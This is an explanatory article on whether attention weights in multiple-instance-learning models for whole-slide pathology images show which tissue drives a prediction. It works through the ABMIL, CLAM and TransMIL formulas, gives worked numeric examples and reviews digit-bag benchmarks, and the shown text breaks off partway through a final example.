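# Whether attention weights in computational pathology identify the tissue behind a prediction

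## How a classifier trained on slide labels produces an attention heatmap

Computational pathology applies machine learning to digitised microscope slides. A laboratory cuts a thin section from a biopsy or a removed organ, stains it (usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which bring out the nuclei and the surrounding tissue) and scans the glass. The scan is called a whole-slide image, or slide for short. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) gives its size as around 10 gigapixels. Researchers train classifiers on these images to find metastases, tell cancer subtypes apart, and predict gene mutations or survival.

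Most of these classifiers learn from a single label per slide. Many also come with a heatmap, a coloured overlay whose warm regions had large weights in the calculation. The way the software builds a heatmap does not guarantee that these regions contain the disease or explain the prediction. Readers tend to assume one or the other, and either may be true for a given model.

### From glass to prediction

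A slide is too large for a neural network to process in one pass, so the software works on pieces. CLAM, the program Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020) describe in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, uses a typical pipeline. It first separates tissue from pale background by thresholding colour saturation in a low-resolution copy of the slide, then crops the tissue into 256 × 256 pixel squares called patches. A small biopsy yields hundreds of patches, while a large specimen at high magnification yields hundreds of thousands. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 10,454 patches per slide across four datasets, with a standard deviation of 6,236.

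Each patch then goes through an encoder, a network that turns the image into a vector. Lu and colleagues used a ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs, which gave 1,024 numbers per patch and shrank the data nearly 200-fold. The encoder is usually frozen, meaning that training on the slide labels does not change its parameters. Later steps cannot recover any information it discards. The encoder is frozen mostly because a graphics processor cannot hold all the patches of a slide and the whole network in memory at once, as Song, Jaume and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology*. Newer pipelines also freeze the encoder but use one pretrained on pathology images. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these, UNI2 and Virchow2.

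Only the two remaining parts, both small, learn from the slide labels. An aggregator pools the thousands of patch vectors into one slide vector, and a prediction head, often a single linear layer, turns that vector into a score for each class.

### One label for ten thousand patches

Labels for single patches would make the problem much easier, but they take a long time to produce. *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images* estimates that annotating every patch in a collection of pancreatic tumour slides would take over 7,100 hours, whereas rough outlines of the tumour took about 20. Song and colleagues point out that for targets such as prognosis or response to therapy, pathologists also have little idea beforehand which label a patch should get. Copying the slide's label onto every patch works tolerably when tumour fills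 most of the slide, but it mislabels nearly every patch on a lymph node with one small metastasis.

Multiple instance learning (MIL) is the usual way out. It treats the slide as a bag and the patches as instances in the bag, and only the bag has a known label. In the standard formulation each patch $k$ of the $K$ patches on a slide has a hidden label $y_k$, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the slide label $Y$ is their maximum:

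$$Y = \max_{k} \, y_k$$

The assumption is that a slide is positive if and only if at least one of its patches is positive. If a slide is labeled negative, every patch on it must therefore be negative, but a positive label doesn't show which patches are positive.

How well the assumption fits depends on the data, and three collections come up repeatedly in this literature:

- CAMELYON16 consists of 399 lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals, on which, as Litjens and colleagues describe, annotators outlined the metastases by hand with the help of a second, tumour-specific stain.
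- TCGA is a US programme, begun in 2006, that profiled over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 cancer types, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*; researchers pair its slides with labels for subtype, mutation or infection.
- BRACS, which Brancati, Anniciello and colleagues (2021), in *BRACS*, introduced, has 547 breast slides in seven categories from normal tissue to invasive carcinoma, and each slide takes the label of the most severe lesion that three pathologists agreed on.

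CAMELYON16 fits the standard assumption closely, since a single metastasis makes the slide positive. BRACS fits an extension of it, in which the slide takes the most severe grade among its patches instead of a maximum over 0 and 1. The TCGA tasks fit badly. The common lung task is to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, so both classes contain tumour and neither is meaningfully "negative". Mutation and infection tasks fit even worse, because a patch may have no label of its own even in principle. Hense and colleagues note that a patch can be impossible to interpret without its surroundings, that one slide can hold evidence for and against the same class, and that the evidence may lie in a combination of regions. They consider the standard formulation unsuitable for most tasks in the field.

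### Attention pooling

The standard assumption suggests scoring every patch and keeping the highest score, but Lu and colleagues observe that only one patch per slide then supplies a training signal. Plain averaging uses every patch, but a small metastasis barely changes the average when most of the tissue is normal. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2021) report in *TransMIL* that tumour covers less than 10% of the tissue on positive CAMELYON16 slides, against more than 80% in the TCGA lung slides. In their comparison, averaging scored an AUC of 0.46 on CAMELYON16 and 0.84 on the lung task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

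Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed an average with learned weights instead. The resulting model, ABMIL, is still the standard one. Let $\mathbf{h}_k$ be the vector of patch $k$, with $M$ entries. The slide vector $\mathbf{z}$ is

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \mathbf{h}_k$$

and the attention weight $a_k$ of each patch is

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j)\}}$$

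Here $\mathbf{V}$ is a learned matrix with $L$ rows and $M$ columns, and $\mathbf{w}$ is a learned vector with $L$ entries. The tanh function maps each entry of $\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k$ into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying by $\mathbf{w}^\top$ then gives the patch's raw attention score, a single number. Softmax exponentiates each raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all patches $j$ on the slide, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one.

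Ilse and colleagues worried that tanh is nearly a straight line for small inputs, which would limit what the weights can express. So they added a gated version:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top (\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_k))\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top (\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_j))\}}$$

$\mathbf{U}$ is a second learned matrix of the same shape as $\mathbf{V}$, sigm is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid part scales each of the $L$ features by a factor between 0 and 1. CLAM uses this gated form with $L = 256$.

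In the simplest case, the prediction head computes a score $s = \mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{z} + b$, where the vector $\mathbf{c}$ and the constant $b$ are learned, and sigm($s$) is the predicted probability that the slide is positive. Training compares this probability with the slide label and adjusts $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{V}$, $\mathbf{U}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $b$ together.

That procedure never checks a patch's weight against what the patch actually shows. The model learns to assign whatever weights help it predict slide labels. The weights are also relative. With 10,000 patches, an even split gives each one 0.0001, and a patch whose raw score is one unit above its neighbour's gets about 2.7 times the neighbour's weight, whether or not either shows disease. The weight $a_k$ sets only how much of $\mathbf{h}_k$ enters the average, and the effect on the slide's score also depends on the head.

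ABMIL combines information from different patches only when it sums their vectors. TransMIL, the model of Shao and colleagues, first applies self-attention, which replaces each patch's vector with a mixture of all the vectors on the slide, weighted by learned pairwise similarity. Comparing every pair among 10,000 patches would take a great deal of computation, so the model approximates the comparison. It has two self-attention layers, and between them a module arranges the patches in a square grid and runs filters of three sizes over it, so that position also affects the result. The self-attention includes an extra vector, the class token, and the head uses only this token to make the prediction. On CAMELYON16, TransMIL reached an AUC of 0.93, against 0.88 for ABMIL. Its heatmap is less direct, however, because there is no longer one weight per patch. Hense and colleagues, for instance, combine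 the weights of successive layers with attention rollout. By the last layer, the vector at a given position also carries information from elsewhere on the slide, so a high weight there may not reflect the tissue at that position.

### From weights to colours

The software knows the coordinates of every patch, so it can paint the weights back onto the slide. Raw weights of around 0.0001 would look uniformly dark, which is why nearly everyone rescales them. Ilse and colleagues stretched them linearly between the lowest and the highest weight in the image:

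$$a'_k = \frac{a_k - \min(\mathbf{a})}{\max(\mathbf{a}) - \min(\mathbf{a})}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of all the weights in the image. Lu and colleagues converted the raw attention scores to percentiles and coloured high ones red and low ones blue. For a smoother picture they cut patches that overlapped by up to 95% and averaged the scores where patches coincided.

Linear rescaling and percentile ranking both work within one slide at a time, and both discard the absolute size of the weights. For example, two slides might have 10,000 patches each. On slide A, one patch has a weight of 0.4 and the other patches share the remaining 0.6. On slide B, every weight lies between 0.00009 and 0.00011, so the model is in effect taking a plain average. After linear rescaling, the top patch on each slide gets a 1 and is coloured the same deep red, and slide B shows the full range of colours although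 its weights hardly differ. Percentiles hide even more, because exactly 1,000 patches land in the top tenth on both slides.

The same thing happens on a slide with no disease, because the weights still sum to one and some patch still has the largest weight. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) trained an ABMIL model on CAMELYON16, rescaled the weights linearly and found strong false hot regions on the tumour-free slides in its examples. Printing a colour scale with the raw weights would reveal some of these cases, but rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 within each slide remains current practice. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales its weights this way, though it presents the heatmaps only as qualitative evidence, reviewed by pathologists.

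### How the heatmap came to serve as an explanation

In addition to accuracy, Ilse and colleagues wanted high weights in a positive bag to go, ideally, to the instances that are likely to be positive themselves, the "key instances" that trigger the label. The weights could then substitute for the missing patch labels.

Their evidence for this was encouraging but small in scale. In one experiment, a bag was a set of handwritten digits and was positive if it contained a 9. In the example they printed, a bag of 13 images, the nines received the high weights. Another experiment used 100 images of colon tissue, with small patches centred on the nuclei, and an image was positive if it contained at least one epithelial cell nucleus. Judged by eye, the heatmap largely matched the true epithelial patches, and they concluded that the weights can produce "a reliable heatmap". Both tasks were defined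 so that the standard assumption holds, and the tissue images were far smaller than a slide.

CLAM, a free software package from Lu and colleagues, made this approach routine. It handles every step from the scanned file to the finished heatmap and produces a separate set of attention weights for each possible diagnosis. CLAM also uses the attention scores during training. For the correct class, it takes the eight patches with the highest attention and the eight with the lowest, labels them as positive and negative examples, and trains an additional classifier to separate them using the patch features. These labels come from the attention scores, so no pathologist has to provide them.

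Although CLAM was trained without outlines, its heatmaps generally traced the border between tumour and normal tissue, even in kidney and lung subtyping, where every training slide contained tumour. Lu and colleagues described the maps as showing the relative contribution of each region to the prediction, and in their colour key, red meant positive evidence and blue meant negative evidence. That key is hard to defend, since softmax weights have no sign and a blue patch has only received a small share of the attention. Lu and colleagues did warn against treating the maps as pixel-perfect outlines, because the scores are only relative.

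Later studies use the same method and describe the attention scores in the same way. *Single‑center weakly supervised deep learning prediction of KRAS, NRAS, BRAF, and HER2* runs CLAM on a frozen pathology encoder to predict mutations in colorectal cancer, and presents the scores as reflecting the contribution of each patch. *A multimodal approach integrating NK cell-associated gene signatures and pathomics* does much the same to distinguish colon tumours from normal tissue. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attention was still the most common source of heatmaps in the field, and that hardly anyone had checked whether the heatmaps were valid.

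### Three meanings of "the culprit patch"

Part of the difficulty in checking is that "valid" can mean several things. Someone who points at a red patch and calls it the culprit may be making any of these claims:

- The patch lies on a lesion. A pathologist's outline can confirm or refute this, and the model's reasoning does not come into it.
- The patch drives the model's output. To find out, one has to change or remove the patch and run the model again, or trace the score back through the network. An outline is no help.
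- The patch shows the biological cause of the label, the tissue change that makes this patient's slide positive. That takes knowledge from outside both the slide and the model, such as a molecular test.

On CAMELYON16, the tissue inside the tumour outline, the tissue that makes the label positive, and the tissue the model responds to are nearly the same if the model works as intended. This makes it easy to demonstrate heatmaps on metastasis detection, but hard to tell which of the three a heatmap identifies.

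A head and neck cancer slide from Hense and colleagues shows how the three can differ. The model had to predict whether the tumour carried human papillomavirus (HPV), a label that came from separate testing, and it wrongly classified this slide as negative. A pathologist outlining the lesion would circle the whole tumour. When Hense and colleagues traced the model's score back to the patches, they found that the patches driving the output were inside the tumour. These pushed the prediction towards "negative" and outweighed a band at the tumour's edge that pushed the other way. At the edge, a pathologist found a raised density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, which is a known but not invariable sign of HPV infection. The best visible trace of the biological cause was therefore in the outweighed tissue. The attention heatmap of the same slide did not explain the negative prediction or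 distinguish the two regions.

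## Why a patch's attention weight differs from its effect on the prediction

The argument that leads from a red patch to a culprit has four steps, which papers seldom write out:

1. A slide is positive because of its positive patches.
2. A model that predicts the label well relies on those patches.
3. The patches a model relies on receive high attention weights.
4. The higher a patch's weight, the larger its effect on the prediction.

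If all four held, the region with the highest attention would be both the diseased tissue and the reason for the output. Many papers assume this. Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, write that attention heatmaps show which parts of an image are responsible for the classification, although they also list several reasons for doubt. Steps 1 to 3 hold for some tasks and models and fail for others. Step 4 is false in general, as a little algebra on the simplest model shows.

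### Whether the model relies on the positive patches

Step 1 restates the standard MIL assumption, which suits cancer detection but not every other task. In an example from Hense and colleagues on survival prediction, a strong immune response suggests longer survival, an aggressive growth pattern suggests shorter survival, and the label depends on the balance between them. A mutation may alter the tumour, its surroundings and the healthy tissue, and a model may need all three. In such tasks there is no set of "positive patches" for a heatmap to highlight.

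Even where positive patches exist, training does not force a model to use them. Anything that predicts the slide label lowers the training loss, including artefacts and differences in staining. Max pooling builds the MIL assumption into the model, because one high-scoring patch makes the whole slide positive, but attention pooling has no such constraint. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which is about scoring single steps in a chain of reasoning when only the final outcome has a label, warns that unconstrained attention weights can lead to degenerate solutions. In pathology, *GCE-MIL* (2026) similarly objects that researchers use attention weights as evidence although training optimises them only for classification accuracy.

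Different sets of attention weights can also produce the same prediction. A slide may have 10,000 weights, but with CLAM's original encoder the slide vector has only 1,024 entries. The weights can therefore vary in at least 8,975 independent directions without changing their sum or the slide vector, so the prediction stays the same whatever the head computes. The attention network cannot produce all of these sets of weights, since it computes each raw score from the patch's own vector, but the slide label does not favor one set over another.

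In language models, too, a token's attention weight can differ from its effect on the prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), a mathematical study of text classifiers, recounts how Brunner and colleagues split attention weights into two parts in 2020 and called one "effective attention". It also describes a transformer that reached a nearly optimal loss with uniform attention because its other parts compensated.

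### What a patch adds to the score

The simplest case is ABMIL with a linear head, where the slide's score is $s = \mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{z} + b$. Substituting the weighted average for $\mathbf{z}$ gives

$$s = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k s_k, \qquad s_k = \mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{h}_k$$

The number $s_k$ is the patch's own score, which the model would give a slide consisting of that patch alone, before adding the bias $b$. The product $a_k s_k$ is the patch's contribution. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the model this way in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* and concluded that attention is not equivalent to contribution, because the heatmap leaves out $s_k$, which comes from the prediction head.

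Contribution is one reasonable meaning of "effect". Another is the change in the score when someone deletes the patch and runs the model again. Let $L = \sum_k a_k s_k$ be the score without the bias, and delete patch $i$. The raw attention scores of the other patches stay the same, since each depends only on its own patch. Softmax now divides by a smaller sum, however, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_i)$. The new score is

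$$L_{-i} = \frac{L - a_i s_i}{1 - a_i}$$

and subtracting the old one gives the effect of the deletion:

$$L_{-i} - L = \frac{a_i (L - s_i)}{1 - a_i}$$

The same quantity equals $a_i (L_{-i} - s_i)$, the patch's weight times the difference between the rest of the slide's score and the patch's score. A patch that scores the same as the rest of the slide has no deletion effect, however large its weight.

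The two measures correspond to different interventions. Replacing a patch's vector with zeros while holding all the attention weights fixed lowers the score by exactly the patch's contribution, $a_i s_i$. Removing the patch entirely redistributes its weight to the other patches.

A third option is to nudge the patch's raw attention score $u_i$ slightly. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, derive the resulting rate of change for a linear head:

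$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u_i} = a_i (s_i - L)$$

This is the deletion formula with the sign reversed and without the division by $1 - a_i$. On a slide with thousands of patches, none with a large weight, the divisor is close to one and the two measures rank the patches almost identically. The rankings differ when a few patches hold most of the weight.

### A slide with three patches

Suppose a slide has three patches and the bias is zero. The scores add up to −0.30 + 1.50 − 0.30 = 0.90. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.71, so the model classifies the slide as positive.

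| Patch | Weight | Own score | Contribution | Score after deletion | Change in score | Probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.30 | 3.0 | +2.1 | 0.95 |
| Tumour | 0.25 | +6 | +1.50 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 0.31 |
| Inflamed tissue | 0.15 | −2 | −0.30 | 1.41 | +0.51 | 0.80 |

The fat has the highest attention weight. After linear rescaling, the fat gets 1, the tumour 0.22 and the inflamed tissue 0, so the tumour would appear near the cold end of the heatmap's colour scale. But the tumour contributes most to the score and is the only patch that raises it, so anyone who concluded from the heatmap that the model called the slide positive because of the fat would be wrong.

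Deleting the fat still moves the score by 2.1, more than deleting the tumour does, and in the opposite direction. The fat carries little evidence of its own but has 60% of the weight in the average, so deleting it raises the tumour's weight from 0.25 to 0.625.

Which patch has the larger effect also depends on the scale. Deleting the fat changes the score more than deleting the tumour does. But the sigmoid flattens out as it approaches 1, so deleting the fat raises the probability by only 0.24, while deleting the tumour lowers it by 0.40. Only deleting the tumour takes the probability below 0.5 and flips the prediction.

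Deleting a patch can even show that it lowers the slide's score when its contribution is positive. If the fat's own score were +0.5, which is weak evidence for the label, its contribution would be +0.30 and the slide's total would be 1.5. Deleting the fat would raise the total to 3.0.

### Where training puts the weight

Step 3, that the patches a model relies on receive high weights, is often roughly true, and the formula from Chraki and colleagues suggests why. On a positive slide, training pushes the slide's score up, so it raises the raw attention of patches that score above the slide's average and lowers that of the rest. Tumour patches occur only on positive slides, so once the head has learned to score them highly, training keeps raising their attention.

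On a negative slide the signs reverse, and training raises the attention of the patches with the lowest scores. Tissue that is clearly normal can therefore also get a high weight. Cai and colleagues describe this outcome, in which typical negative patches get high attention because they let the model predict "negative" with confidence. The same kind of tissue also occurs on positive slides, where it may keep much of its weight.

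In the formula, the gradient on a patch's raw score is also proportional to the patch's current weight, so a patch that starts with very little attention receives very little training signal. This may be one reason attention sometimes collapses onto a few regions, which Chraki and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Weight and vector size can also trade off against each other. The own score $\mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{h}_k$ grows with the length of the patch's vector, so a long vector with a small weight can contribute as much as a short vector with a large one. A frozen encoder fixes the lengths of the vectors that leave it, but Hense and colleagues note that most models add a small trainable network before the pooling step, and this network can stretch or shrink them. Consider a second model that gives the three patches these values:

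- fat: weight 0.80 and own score −0.375
- tumour: weight 0.05 and own score +30
- inflamed tissue: weight 0.15 and own score −2

The three contributions, their total of 0.90 and the training loss on this slide are unchanged, but the tumour patch now has the lowest attention weight on the heatmap.

Learned attention weights can be a poor guide to which parts of a scan determine its label, as a radiology study shows. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, used 33,734 CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen. Each model learned from one label per scan, such as whether there was bleeding in the skull, and weighted the scan's two-dimensional slices. Radiologists had also labelled every slice, so Harvey and colleagues could check the weights against those labels. Their baseline was a bell curve centred on the middle slice of every scan, computed without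 using the images. It located the positive slices better than existing attention-based and transformer-based models did.

The baseline benefits from lesions clustering near the middle of these scans. The result does not show whether the models relied on the wrong slices or relied on the right ones without weighting them highly. Either way, a slice's position was a better guide to the lesion than its learned weight. Steps 2 and 3 cannot both have held well in those models, even though the scans fit the standard MIL assumption by construction.

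### Weights have no sign

Softmax produces only positive numbers, so a weight cannot show whether a patch is evidence for or against the label. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of benign mimics, patches of normal tissue that look like cancer. A model that has learned to distinguish them from cancer may need to give them high weights because they are useful evidence against it, and they then look the same as the tumour on the heatmap.

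The problem gets worse with more than two classes. The head has a separate vector $\mathbf{c}$ for each class, so each patch has one score per class but, in standard ABMIL, only one attention weight. Javed and colleagues consider a model that sorts slides into benign, suspicious and malignant. A patch with a high attention weight in that model could be important for one or more of the three classes. CLAM partly solves this by using separate attention weights for each class, but the weights within a class are still all positive.

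Papers that describe the weights as contributions do not account for the missing sign. For example, *Multi-Attention Multiple Instance Learning* (2021) combines several sets of attention weights into one weight per patch to identify which patches have the largest impact on the predicted class. The paper calls this weight the patch's importance, but the combined weights are again positive and sum to one, and they are calculated without using the head.

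Adding a prediction for each patch can restore the sign. *Beyond attention* (2023) selects the high-attention regions of a slide and divides them by whether the patches' prediction scores are high or low, which separates normal from tumour tissue within those regions. *DTFD-MIL* multiplies each patch's weighted vector by the gradient of the class score, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the vector. For a linear head, the gradient is $\mathbf{c}$, so the product is the patch's contribution up to a constant factor.

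Attention weights in text classifiers have the same limitation. Lopardo and colleagues compared several methods of explaining how a model classified the sentiment of a sentence. All of the methods marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only two, neither of which used attention weights, showed that it counted against a positive classification.

### Weights add up to one on every slide

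The weights must add up to one, but the contributions don't have to. $L$ is a weighted average of the patch scores, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If every patch on a tumour-free slide has a negative score, every contribution is negative and the model confidently predicts "negative", but the attention heatmap still has a hottest patch. This is consistent with *DTFD-MIL*, which found that most of the false hot regions on tumour-free slides correctly showed up as negative when the heatmap was coloured by the signed patch signal instead of by attention.

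The fixed total also makes a patch's weight depend on how much similar tissue is on the slide. Suppose one slide has a single tumour patch with a weight of 0.8, and another has 1,000 nearly identical tumour patches whose weights add up to 0.8, or 0.0008 each. The tumour as a whole has the same influence on the prediction in both cases, but deleting one of the 1,000 patches barely changes the prediction because the weights of the other 999 increase to compensate.

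A patch's attention weight is its exponentiated raw attention divided by the slide's total, so weights from different slides are hard to compare. Cai and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the patch's own score by its exponentiated raw attention, without dividing by the total. The result can be positive or negative and does not depend on the number of patches.

### Heads with a hidden layer

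Everything so far applies to models with a linear head. Some models instead use a small neural network with a hidden layer, so their score is not a sum of one term per patch.

Suppose a hidden unit measures how far some tissue feature exceeds 0.5 in the slide vector, and outputs zero if it does not. Two tumour patches each have a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1 for this feature, and all other patches have a value of 0. The slide vector's value is then 0.6, and the unit outputs 0.1. Deleting either tumour patch raises the other's weight only to 0.43, so the output falls to zero. Each patch therefore has a measured effect of 0.1, and the two effects add up to twice the unit's output. Javed and colleagues describe such a case without numbers, in which two tumour patches with moderate attention together give strong evidence of malignancy. Their remedy is a model that scores each weighted patch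 separately and then adds up the scores, so that the head cannot combine patches in this way.

Several papers attribute the difference mainly to non-linearity. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025), for instance, correctly argues that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially because of non-linear activations in the network. But a linear head does not by itself make the weights trustworthy. The three-patch slide example uses a linear head, and its weights still identify the wrong tissue. A linear head does make it possible to calculate exactly how much the weights differ from the patches' effects on the prediction.

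### Patches that exchange information

In TransMIL the vectors mix before the model pools them. A simplified version with one self-attention layer shows the consequence. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share that position $i$ takes from patch $j$, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ the vector that patch $j$ passes on. If the model then pools the positions with weights $a_i$ and applies a linear head, the score without the bias is

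$$L = \sum_{j} \Big( \sum_{i} a_i \, p_{ij} \Big) \, \mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{v}_j$$

The bracketed term is patch $j$'s total share of the slide vector, and the weight at the patch's own position determines only part of that share. Suppose the fat's position has a weight of 0.60 but takes 70% of its content from the tumour. Then 42% of the slide vector is tumour information that comes through the fat's position, but a heatmap of the weights $a_i$ would highlight the fat.

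Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers, roughly estimates the bracketed term. It leaves out the factor $\mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{v}_j$, so, like ABMIL's weights, it does not reflect that factor's sign or size. The effect of deleting a patch is also harder to predict, because deletion changes the attention shares at every position and no short formula gives the result.

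Chraki and colleagues found that TransMIL classified the CAMELYON16 slides slightly better than ABMIL, with an AUC of 99.9 against 98.7 out of 100, but its attention scores were much worse at picking out the tumour patches. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every tumour patch ranks above every other patch, was 28.2 for TransMIL and 93.2 for ABMIL. Since TransMIL classifies metastases almost perfectly, it is probably using the tumour. The mixing of patches is therefore a likely explanation for its low precision-recall result, though the comparison does not isolate the mixing from the other differences between the two architectures.

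### When weight and contribution agree

For ABMIL with a linear head, ranking patches by weight gives the same order as ranking them by contribution if the patches' own scores are all positive and do not fall as the weights rise. The full set of patches on a slide rarely meets this condition exactly, but the most heavily weighted patches may. For example, tumour patches on a metastasis slide tend to look alike, so their own scores are similar and their contributions are roughly proportional to their weights.

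If most of the weight in the three-patch example moves to the tumour, the tumour ranks first by every measure. With weights of 0.80 for the tumour, 0.12 for the fat and 0.08 for the inflamed tissue, the tumour contributes 4.80 to the score and the other two patches together subtract 0.22, which gives a total of 4.58. Deleting the tumour lowers the score by 5.68, while deleting either of the others raises it by less than 0.7. The order of the other two patches still depends on the measure, because the fat has more weight but the inflamed tissue subtracts more from the score.

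Low weights can be more informative than high ones. The size of a patch's contribution cannot exceed $a_i \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert$, where the double bars denote the length of a vector. If all the patch vectors on a slide have about the same length, a very small weight therefore rules out a large contribution from that patch, but a large weight does not establish one. Javed and colleagues similarly describe high attention as something that can be necessary but not sufficient for crediting a patch with the prediction. With a linear head, it is necessary only if no patch vector is much longer than the others. Even then, thousands of low-weight patches can add up. For example, 9,000 patches with a weight of 0.00005 each account for 45% of the total weight in the slide vector.

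If the head is linear, it is easy to check whether the conditions hold for a particular model. Multiplying each patch vector by $\mathbf{c}$ gives the own scores, and the contributions and deletion effects can then be calculated from the formulas without running the model again. With a hidden layer or self-attention, one has to rerun the model on altered slides or trace the score back through the network.

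## Tests on artificial bags where the deciding items are known

On a real slide, nobody can list exactly which patches made the label positive. A pathologist's outline comes close for metastases, but it leaves out any evidence against the label, and no such outline exists for a mutation. With artificial bags, the experimenter writes the rule that turns items into a label, so an explanation can be checked item by item. If attention weights fail this check, the cause can't be a careless outline or disputed biology.

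### Bags that contain a nine

The digit test by Ilse and colleagues gave the most favourable result for attention. In their printed examples, the nines that made a bag positive received high weights. They chose the 9 because it is easy to mistake for a 7 or a 4. With about 10 images per bag and 100 training bags, ABMIL reached an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.841 for a model that averaged the image vectors with equal weights. But they did not score the weights over all 1,000 test bags, so the evidence that attention finds the nines is limited to a few printed examples.

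Their other results also show that high accuracy on this task is no evidence that the weights have located the nines. With 500 training bags, the equal-weight model reached 0.984 and ABMIL 0.986, although equal weights carry no information about where the nines are. The encoder in these models was not frozen, so it could learn to give nines distinctive vectors that remain detectable after averaging.

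Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020) did score the weights in *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning*, using a larger version of the task with 400 digits per bag. About 10% of the images in a positive bag were nines. ABMIL classified 99.6% of the bags correctly, but its weights were concentrated on a few easily recognised nines, and most of the other nines fell below the detection threshold. A model that scored each image separately and kept the highest score found the nines better but classified only 80.4% of the bags correctly.

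Part of this failure may come from linear rescaling, which Shin and colleagues applied within each bag before the threshold. If one nine has a very large weight, rescaling pushes the weights of the other nines towards zero, even if they still rank above every other digit. Many pathology heatmaps are rescaled the same way, so a region that shows low attention on them may well contain positive tissue.

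### Bags with evidence on both sides

A bag that is positive because of a 9 contains no evidence against its label. Hense and colleagues used three digit tasks that are closer to what they expect in tissue. They took 4-Bags from earlier work by Early and colleagues and designed the other two:

- **4-Bags:** the bag is class 1 if it contains an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it contains a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it contains both, and class 0 if it contains neither.
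- **Pos-Neg:** the digits 4, 6 and 8 count for class 1, and 5, 7 and 9 count against it. The bag is class 1 if it contains more different digits of the first kind than of the second. Repeats do not count.
- **Adjacent Pairs:** the bag is class 1 if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as a 2 and a 3.

Each digit had a one-half probability of being permitted in a given bag, and the bag's 30 images were then drawn from the permitted digits. A pretrained network turned each image into 512 numbers, much as a frozen encoder does with patches. Each model was trained 30 times on 2,000 bags and tested on 1,000.

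Every image then received a true evidence score for each class: +1 if it supports the class, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is irrelevant. In 4-Bags, for example, an 8 scores +1 for classes 1 and 3 and −1 for classes 0 and 2. In Adjacent Pairs, a 4 supports class 1 only if the bag also contains a 3, and otherwise scores 0. To compare an explanation with these scores, Hense and colleagues averaged two areas under the precision-recall curve:

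$$\text{AUPRC-2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{AUPRC}(\mathbf{e}^{+}, \mathbf{s}) + \text{AUPRC}(\mathbf{e}^{-}, -\mathbf{s})\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the list of explanation scores, $\mathbf{e}^{+}$ marks the supporting images and $\mathbf{e}^{-}$ marks the opposing ones. The result is 1 if every supporting image ranks at the top and every opposing image at the bottom. Chance level depends on how many images of each kind the bags contain, so it differs between tasks.

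The table gives the mean AUPRC-2 for four kinds of score. "Single image" is the model's output for a bag containing only the image being scored, and relevance propagation traces the output score back through the network.

| Score | 4-Bags, ABMIL | 4-Bags, TransMIL | Pos-Neg, ABMIL | Pos-Neg, TransMIL | Adjacent Pairs, ABMIL | Adjacent Pairs, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
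| Attention | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Single image | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Attention did worst on Pos-Neg, where it barely beat random scores. The ABMIL models predicted the labels well on that task, with an AUC of 0.97, and relevance propagation recovered most of the evidence from the same models. So the models had learned which digits count for and against the label, but their attention weights did not show it.

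A small Pos-Neg bag shows why. Suppose it holds six images, a 4, a 6, a 5, a 0, a 1 and a 2. Two different digits count for class 1 and one counts against it, so the bag is class 1. Suppose also that an ABMIL model with a linear head gives these values:

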